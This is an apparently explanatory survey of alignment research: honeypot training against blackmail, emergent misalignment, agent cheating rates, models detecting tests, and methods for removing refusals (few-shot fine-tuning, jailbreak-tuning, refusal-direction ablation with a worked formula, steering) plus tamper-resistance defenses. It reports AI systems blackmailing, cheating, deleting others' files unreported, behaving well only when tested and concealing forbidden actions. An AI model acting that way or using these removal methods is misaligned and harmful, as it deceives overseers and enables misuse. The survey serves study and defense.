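The honeypots did not distinguish between the last two training sets in the table, but a broader automated audit did. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, while training on imitation honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the separate audit measures. Anthropic's products showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so training on the test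 had made the problem harder to detect without removing most of it.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

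The researchers tried many training sets on the same honeypots, so the best set's score may be partly due to luck, though its result on the broader audit makes that less likely. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, which was one of the causes OpenAI identified after the July breach.

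Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious method failed and a less obvious one worked. But it suggests that Anthropic still can't count on new training to carry over to other contexts.

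Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had public tests and, as with filters, success against a known failure is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has described.

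### One bad habit can spread

Bad behavior can also generalize, sometimes further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. They asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

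*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) highlights a comparison by Betley and colleagues in which presenting the same insecure code as material for a security course largely eliminated the broad misbehavior. The misbehavior therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote the code, not on the code itself.

A leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens the malicious ones. The persona paper found that training in four unrelated subjects involved the same small set of directions in a model's activations. These directions were present before any fine-tuning. Removing them during fine-tuning cut broad misbehavior from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%.

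*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably make a model misbehave, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. This suggests that training a model to answer like a villain affects its behavior more than training it on text about villains. Kutasov and colleagues did change models' behavior by training them on stories, but they generated those stories specifically to portray good AIs.

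The explanation isn't settled. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that accounts like these rely too much on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals. It investigates whether the spread is surprising from the base model's perspective.

### Is good behavior one trait?

In the insecure-code experiments, the effect of training on the same code depended on the code's purpose, and in the honeypot experiments, the effect of training on the same refusal to misbehave depended on the reasons given with it. Training seems to have taught the model what kind of assistant it was, as well as what to do. If so, good behavior is partly a single trait, and a few million tokens of good advice can improve how a model acts when it has tools.

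The same connection makes small flaws in training more dangerous. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on invalid solutions to math problems made it more inclined toward evil. Bad training data in one subject may therefore damage a model's behavior in others.

But the trait appears on some prompts and not others. Even the insecure-code model gave acceptable answers to most questions, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misbehavior as broad but uneven. *Knowingly Wrong* also summarizes work by Dubiński and colleagues on apparent cures, such as diluting the bad examples or adding harmless training afterward. These hid the misbehavior from general tests, but the model still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad examples.

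Refusals can also be uneven across kinds of requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* notes that leading models refuse virtually all direct requests for help with a crime. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone of something harmful, without a jailbreak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics, so training can close this gap. A good result on one kind of request is some evidence of how a model will handle another, but it is far from a guarantee.

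### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

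The table combines rates from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
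| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The wide range suggests that capable agents don't inevitably cheat. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide a serious weakness. A rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats in about one in 25 runs whatever the task, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others.

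*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that cheating on chores signals worse behavior when more is at stake. InternetUA cites some evidence for this connection, an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found that they cheated 33.0% of the time. Strict warnings reduced this to 8.5%, but a warning increased cheating in four models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five leading models it tested, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Both tests predate the newest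 models in Gray Swan's ranking, so training may account for some of the difference in rates.

A model's low rate of cheating when it works alone is also a poor guide to how it will behave in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When Vaid gave such agents a new problem and no record of other agents' work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record.

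### Whether the model or the interface refused

Refusal tests are also harder to interpret because something other than the model may have refused. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on December 1, 2026. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and tests whether refusals withstand common jailbreaks.

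Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface, the service through which customers send requests. If a classifier in the interface blocks a request, the refusal is no evidence that the model is aligned.

Suppose two hosted products each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests. In product A, the interface blocks 5 and the model refuses 90. In product B, the interface blocks 60 and the model refuses 35. The products are equally safe while the interface is in place. If someone stole the weights, A's model would still refuse at least 90 of the requests, but B's might refuse anywhere from 35 to 95, because nobody knows how it would have answered the 60 that never reached it. Finding the actual number for either model requires testing it with the interface's protections off.

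The index also tests open-weight models without safety classifiers and tests hosted models through their developers' own services. These are the conditions a determined attacker would face. But if a hosted model scores higher than an open-weight one, the difference could come from better alignment training, a classifier or both.

The index measures only whether a product refuses harmful requests from people, which is a narrow part of alignment. A model could refuse every such request and still cheat on harmless ones.

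### When a model may recognize the test

All these results are harder to interpret if models behave differently when they detect a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misbehavior unexpectedly dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5. When researchers then used steering to weaken the model's internal representation of being in a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so the true rate in situations the model doesn't recognize as tests might be different, but the 0% result overstated how well-behaved the model was.

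Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a share m of all other situations. Testers will then measure a misbehavior rate of m × (1 − r). If m is 8% and r is 95%, they will measure 0.4%, one-twentieth of the rate in real use. They could measure zero because the model never misbehaves or because it recognizes every test.

Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on imitation honeypots, so the model may have learned to behave well in scenes that look staged. It could have learned this without plotting to deceive its developers.

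A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model seemed to recognize a test without mentioning it. The descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

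Methods that look inside a model matter more as its written reasoning reveals less, a trend that Lindsey also reports for Claude Mythos 5.2. Real incidents also help, because they show that misbehavior isn't confined to tests, though they don't show how common it is. Lindsey notes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

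### What alignment can support alone

Researchers disagree about how well aligned current models are, partly because they apply different standards. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. He thought that what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection might compare well with what a typical person would want. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* judges models by their everyday work. It describes AIs that play down problems and sometimes convince reviewers that unfinished work is done. A model could have decent values on reflection and still have these habits.

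A developer deciding how far to rely on alignment needs to know how rare failures are, but passing tests only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model passes all of n independent tests, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 passed tests, that limit is 0.1%, or up to 1,000 failures in a million tasks. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognize them as tests.

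Alignment alone may therefore be enough where failures do little harm and are easy to reverse, as when a model drafts emails that a person reads before sending. But current evidence doesn't justify relying on it alone where a single failure could be disastrous, or where an agent works among other agents in untested conditions. Kutasov and colleagues, whose results are among the most encouraging, say their methods are not sufficient on their own and recommend aggressive monitoring during training.

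Stronger models could change this balance in either direction. *Returning to ARC*, an online post about alignment research, says developers have "only very crude tools" for controlling how models generalize. It includes a guess of 20% to 30% for the chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That guess covers control methods as well as alignment methods, so it is not a reason to rely on external safeguards alone.

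## How alignment is removed from the weights

Alignment training can improve a model's behavior in situations the training never covered, but anyone who can change the weights can undo it. Removing a model's refusals takes far less data and money than instilling them. Researchers have removed refusals by fine-tuning a model, deleting part of its activations, and steering it. Fine-tuning and steering can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

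### Fine-tuning on a handful of examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models, both now very old, on several kinds of data. One was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune, and the other was a small open-weight model from Meta's Llama 2 family. The researchers then made 330 requests that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share given the most harmful grade.

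| Data used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient assistant, none harmful in itself | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| A public collection of ordinary instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |

The starting rates differ because Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt with each kind of data. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, whereas the developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make their models safe. The test requests were not in the training data, so a few examples had made the models comply with harmful requests in general. The researchers concluded that safety training had made only "relatively surface-level changes".

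This is hard to prevent by screening customers' data. The ten obedience examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged them.

The last row of the table concerns customers who mean no harm. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor students could weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may erase some of the model's safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less cautious. In both models, refusals about fraud and malware consistently weakened more than most others.

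Testing a model again after fine-tuning would catch accidental damage but might miss deliberate tampering. The researchers built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hidden trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

### Fine-tuning hosted models

By 2025, companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models often screened the training data. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) got past this screening by fine-tuning models to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. The method, called jailbreak-tuning, worked on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The services offering OpenAI's and Anthropic's models screened training data, but Google's did not.

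An ordinary jailbreak often makes a model's answers worse, as Anthropic found when it tested jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4. Jailbreak-tuning mostly avoids this decline. Murphy and colleagues scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The most effective form of jailbreak-tuning brought every model's score close to 1. They also tested four OpenAI models on general knowledge. Three did about as well as before the tuning, and the fourth did worse.

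Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to do more damage when researchers fine-tuned a model on them. The data points were few, but if the pattern holds, finding and fixing the strongest jailbreaks could also make a model harder to corrupt through fine-tuning.

Murphy and colleagues say that releasing any model that people can fine-tune amounts to releasing its "evil twin", which is just as capable but will help with anything. This is most accurate for open-weight models, because the developer of a hosted model can still run classifiers on the customized version, suspend the customer's account or withdraw the model. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the results don't show how well today's fine-tuning services resist attempts to remove alignment. In several cases, though, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

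### Training on a single request

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (February 2026) removed alignment using a single training request, less data than earlier methods needed. They used a form of reinforcement learning that normally makes models more helpful and better behaved. The model writes several answers to a request, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In this case, answers that complied with a harmful request received high scores.

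The tests covered 15 open-weight models from six families, with 7 billion to 20 billion weights each. The request was fairly mild and didn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content, but the models became more willing to help with many other kinds of harm. In a test covering 44 categories of harm, the share of requests that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B complied with rose from 13% to 93%.

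To compare methods, Russinovich and colleagues multiplied the share of harmful requests the model complied with by the share of its general ability it kept. A model that complied with 90% of requests and kept 95% of its ability would score 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. Training on a single request scored 79% on average, nearly as high as the 81% for training on a larger set.

The researchers didn't give the model any harmful answers to copy. The training could only reinforce answers the model already sometimes produced, so the model must have been able to write harmful answers before anyone tampered with it.

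Microsoft (2026) cautions that the result doesn't mean alignment is ineffective, since alignment meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. The experiment is consistent with this because it shows what happens after someone retrains a model, not how often the original model fails. Microsoft advises teams to repeat their safety tests whenever they adapt a model.

### Removing the refusal direction

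Refusals can also be removed without further training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one direction in the activations.

One can treat a model's activations at each step as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations while a model read harmful requests and averaged them, then did the same for harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

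d = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector, r, which has the same direction and a length of 1. The dot product r·x then measures how far an activation x extends in that direction. To remove the direction, one subtracts that part of x:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Suppose that activations had only three numbers, and that the averages were (5, 6, 1) for harmful requests and (2, 2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a new request produces x = (4, 7, 9), then

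r·x = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 + 0 × 9 = 8.

Subtracting 8 × r = (4.8, 6.4, 0) from x leaves x′ = (−0.8, 0.6, 9). The dot product of r and x′ is zero, so nothing remains in the refusal direction. The third number is unchanged because the third number of r is zero. In a real model, the operation removes one dimension out of thousands, which helps explain why it does so little damage to the model's other abilities.

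Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and that adding it to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers also showed that changing the weights can stop the model from ever producing anything in this direction. This is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction at every step, but it is permanent, and the altered model can be copied like any other. For a model with 70 billion weights, the change cost less than $5 in computing. Llama 3 70B's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 79.9% to 79.8%. Scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. That test includes questions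 about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a tendency to refuse may raise a model's score.

A system prompt sometimes restored much of the lost protection. With the direction removed, a small Llama 2 model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with Meta's standard one, which includes safety instructions. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family complied with most harmful requests either way. A system prompt might therefore give some protection to a company that installs an altered model by mistake, but someone who removed the refusals on purpose would leave it out.

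Russinovich and colleagues compared publicly available models altered in this way with their own. The table gives their results for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Test | Original model | Refusal direction removed | Trained on a single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench (harmful requests) | 13% | 70% | 93% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0% | 98% | 94% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0% | 98% | 96% |
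| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0% | 96% | 91% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 0% | 18% | 46% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49% | 55% | 55% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69% | 66% | 59% |

Both methods eliminated nearly all refusals on three of the tests. The much lower StrongREJECT scores may be due to stricter grading, since they also depend on how useful an answer is. If so, the altered models complied more often than they gave useful answers.

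### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues presented their work as evidence that such a direction exists, not as a full account of refusal. They said that the direction might represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself, and that the finding might not apply to larger or proprietary models.

Later researchers found a more complicated structure. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses. Some of these responses concerned dangerous content, and others concerned requests that were incomplete or that the model couldn't carry out. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0.

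Yet adding any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected how it refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests they had other reasons to decline. A single direction is therefore too simple a description of refusal in general, but it describes refusals of harmful requests, which matter for misuse, fairly well.

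According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

If that is also true of models whose refusals someone has removed, a company running one could use a probe to detect harmful requests, but one experiment gives reason for doubt. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, examined a small Llama model with its refusal direction removed. Its activations for harmful and harmless requests differed clearly before it began to answer, but as it wrote harmful answers, its activations came to resemble those for harmless requests. A probe might therefore work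 best before the model starts to answer.

### Steering can weaken refusal by accident

Researchers and companies use steering, which doesn't change the weights, to adjust a model's style or study how it works. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) asked whether steering for harmless purposes affects safety. They began with random vectors, which don't represent anything in particular.

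Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful test requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Across 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, compliance averaged 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers had chosen steering strengths that barely affected the models' general abilities. For the Llama model, accuracy on a knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

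Vectors with a recognizable meaning were no safer. The researchers steered the Llama model with 1,000 vectors for concepts found inside it, and harmful compliance again averaged 4.6%. A vector for Portuguese made the model write in Portuguese, but also made it comply with a request it had refused. Of the 1,000 vectors, 817 led the model to comply with at least one harmful request, and 353 with at least five. The worst vector led it to comply with 35 of the 100 requests.

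A vector that defeated refusal on one request usually failed on others, so a company can't identify the dangerous vectors by trying each on a few requests. These averages describe accidental failures of refusal, but Korznikov and colleagues found that someone deliberately looking for harmful vectors could raise compliance about fourfold over random steering, though the gain varied widely between models.

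Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models toward traits such as flattery and openness. Steering usually changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points, but it had much larger effects when combined with simple jailbreaks. Across the experiments, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait.

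Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the refusal direction. In five of the six models, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors affected safety, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. Removing the overlapping part of a vector reduced its effect on safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* similarly reports that removing one harmful component can restore a model's safety while mostly preserving the intended effect.

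Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between the refusal direction and the vectors that defeated refusal in their tests. This is expected for random vectors, because in a space with n dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or less than 2%. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering disrupts the computation that leads to a refusal. Both explanations could be right, because the two groups studied different vectors. Li and colleagues' vectors came from contrasting examples of behavior, which may also differ along the refusal direction.

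These side effects also complicate research that uses steering to study alignment, such as Anthropic's attempt to learn how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. Researchers can compare the results with those from random vectors of the same strength, which can help show how much of a change comes from the act of steering rather than from the chosen vector.

### Why so little is enough

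One explanation is that alignment training mainly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) calls this shallow safety alignment. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), the probabilities an aligned model assigns to possible next tokens differ from those of its base model almost exclusively over the first few tokens of the answer. Once an answer starts with an apology, the rest is likely to be a refusal, so training can make a model look safe by making that opening more likely.

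As a simplified illustration, the chance of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Suppose, hypothetically, that training cuts the chance that a model starts to comply with a harmful request to 1%, but that once it starts, it still has a 90% chance of giving a harmful answer. The model then gives a harmful answer to 0.9% of such requests, which looks safe. If something makes the model start by complying, the rate rises to 90%.

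If this explanation is right, making an unaligned model more likely to start its response with a few refusal tokens should make it about as safe as an aligned one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that it does. The explanation also predicts that an aligned model will continue with a harmful answer if someone writes a compliant opening to its response. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this because they control the text it continues.

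Kuo and colleagues' results give this second prediction only weak support. Starting Llama 3.1 8B's answers with the same generic, compliant opening raised the success rate from 13% to 20% on one set of harmful requests, from 5% to 10% on another and from 7% to 11% on a third. Removing the refusal direction raised it to 85%, 97% and 97%. The comparison favors removal, because the researchers counted removal as successful on a request if any of 96 versions of it worked, but they tried only one opening. An opening written for each request might have done better. Still, the model often avoided giving a harmful answer after a compliant start, so its alignment wasn't confined to the first few words.

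*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models also still detect harm internally deep into an answer. The signal is especially clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This is consistent with the idea that a model can detect harm without acting on it. The refusal direction may be consistent with this idea too, since Arditi and colleagues measured it after the end of the request, just before the model starts its answer.

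Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a second explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that aligned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. Pretraining uses vastly more data than alignment does, so they expect new data to disturb alignment far more. As a rough illustration, 100 new examples would add 1% to an alignment set of 10,000 but only 0.00001% to a pretraining set of a billion.

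This explanation predicts that further training will weaken aligned behavior quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approaches its pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in models of several types and sizes. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. If that trend continues, alignment will become easier to undo as developers train larger models on more data.

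Elasticity could explain why ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. It doesn't fully explain the more targeted methods, which seem to remove refusal fairly selectively. A model that simply reverted to its pretrained state should also lose much of its ability to follow instructions, which it gains mainly in post-training. GPT-OSS-20B kept most of that ability when its refusals disappeared. Its instruction-following score fell from 69% to 66% after removal of the refusal direction and to 59% after training on a single request.

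The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Shallow alignment describes where training changes a model's answers, and elasticity describes how further training undoes the change. If the problem is shallowness, developers could train models to return to a refusal partway through an answer. If it is the imbalance in data, they may need to give a model much more safety training or begin it during pretraining.

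### Refusals, knowledge and goals

Kuo and colleagues point out that attackers often use fine-tuning to remove refusals, because pretrained models already contain broad knowledge relevant to many harmful tasks. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so the altered model still can't explain a procedure that it never learned and can't work out. The danger therefore depends on the model's abilities. It was limited for Llama 2 and would be much greater for an open-weight model able to help make a biological weapon.

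Someone could also fine-tune a model to add dangerous knowledge, but they would normally need that knowledge in a form suitable for training. Ten examples can make a model willing to answer thousands of questions, but they are too few to teach it thousands of answers it doesn't know.

Removing refusals also does not give a model harmful goals of its own. In preliminary tests, Arditi and colleagues found no change in a model's personality or its behavior outside refusal when they removed the refusal direction. The altered model still did what its user asked, so the main danger is misuse. Fine-tuning can do broader damage, as emergent misalignment shows, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only a minority of questions after training on thousands of examples of insecure code. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The models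 and tests differ, but these results suggest that broad changes of character are harder to produce than compliance with harmful requests.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) managed to tamper with all 21 open-weight models they tested in *TamperBench*. They judged the models' safety only by their answers to harmful requests, though they also checked that the models kept most of their general ability. Much less is known about whether tampering would remove honesty, respect for human oversight or reluctance to cheat as easily as it removes refusals. Researchers could find out by running the blackmail and sabotage scenarios from *Teaching Claude Why* on a model before and after removing its refusals. If the model behaved the same way both times, alignment training would still offer some protection against misalignment in altered models, even after it had stopped protecting against misuse.

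## Whether alignment can be made hard to remove

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply, so researchers have looked for ways to make tampering harder or less rewarding. Some try to make refusals, or blocks on dangerous knowledge, survive further training. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. Outside testers have broken most defenses designed to survive further training. Leaving knowledge out has held up better so far, but mainly in small models and on harmless substitutes for dangerous subjects.

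### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to make safeguards durable is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it mainly to knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They began by training Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that text on a forbidden subject produced scrambled activations. An attacker can easily undo this safeguard by itself, so they then repeated the following round 750 times:

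1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In each step, the training program adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples.
2. Measure how well the copy now handles the subject.
3. Estimate which change to the original weights would have made the attack less successful.
4. Make a small change in that direction, while also training the original to keep its other abilities.

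In mathematical terms, TAR looks for weights θ that minimize

a × T(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. T is low if the attacked model still does badly on the forbidden subject, R is low if the original model keeps its useful abilities, and a and b set the balance between the two.

Training the model to make the attacked copy's predictions as wrong as possible gave it resistance to only the first few steps of a simulated attack, after which the copy's predictions recovered. When the model was trained to make those predictions as uncertain as possible, the resistance lasted throughout the attack.

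An early version of the work claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and tested 28 attacks. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports 26 attacks. The table shows its biosecurity results on WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Biosecurity score before attacks | Average biosecurity score after attacks | Score on other subjects before attacks |
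|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an earlier method for suppressing knowledge | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR was weaker against some forms of fine-tuning than others.

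Related defenses alter the model's activations in other ways. Representation noising pushes the activations for harmful questions toward random noise. Circuit breakers redirect the activations for harmful text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. SEAM, a "self-destructing" defense, is designed so that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general abilities.

### Why defenders' own tests mislead

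*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated the published tests of TAR and representation noising on models released by the defenses' developers. The original test of representation noising always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In some settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. Three of the original attacks on TAR each raised the biosecurity score above 60% in at least one of five runs.

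The published results fell within the range Qi and colleagues found, so they weren't necessarily wrong. But an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, the defense has a 70% chance of looking successful in a single test, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of breaking it.

Other small changes also helped the attacks. Attacks succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues used a popular fine-tuning program instead of the defenders' own software. TAR made the first steps of some attacks unstable, which damaged the attacker's copy of the model, but attackers could avoid this with slightly different settings. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone also restored much of the biosecurity score, which suggests that the model still had the knowledge.

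The question format could also hide that knowledge. The first released TAR model scored about 25% when Qi and colleagues used the test's standard format, but over 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format. A second version fixed this problem but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a set of math word problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also gave harmful answers to 18.8% of requests on one test, up from 4.3%, so suppressing weapons knowledge had weakened its refusals.

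A developer testing its own defense can also end up fitting it to the tests. Tamirisa and colleagues added some of their attacks after finding that these attacks broke earlier versions of TAR. That is a sensible way to improve a defense, but it makes those attacks a weaker test of the final version.

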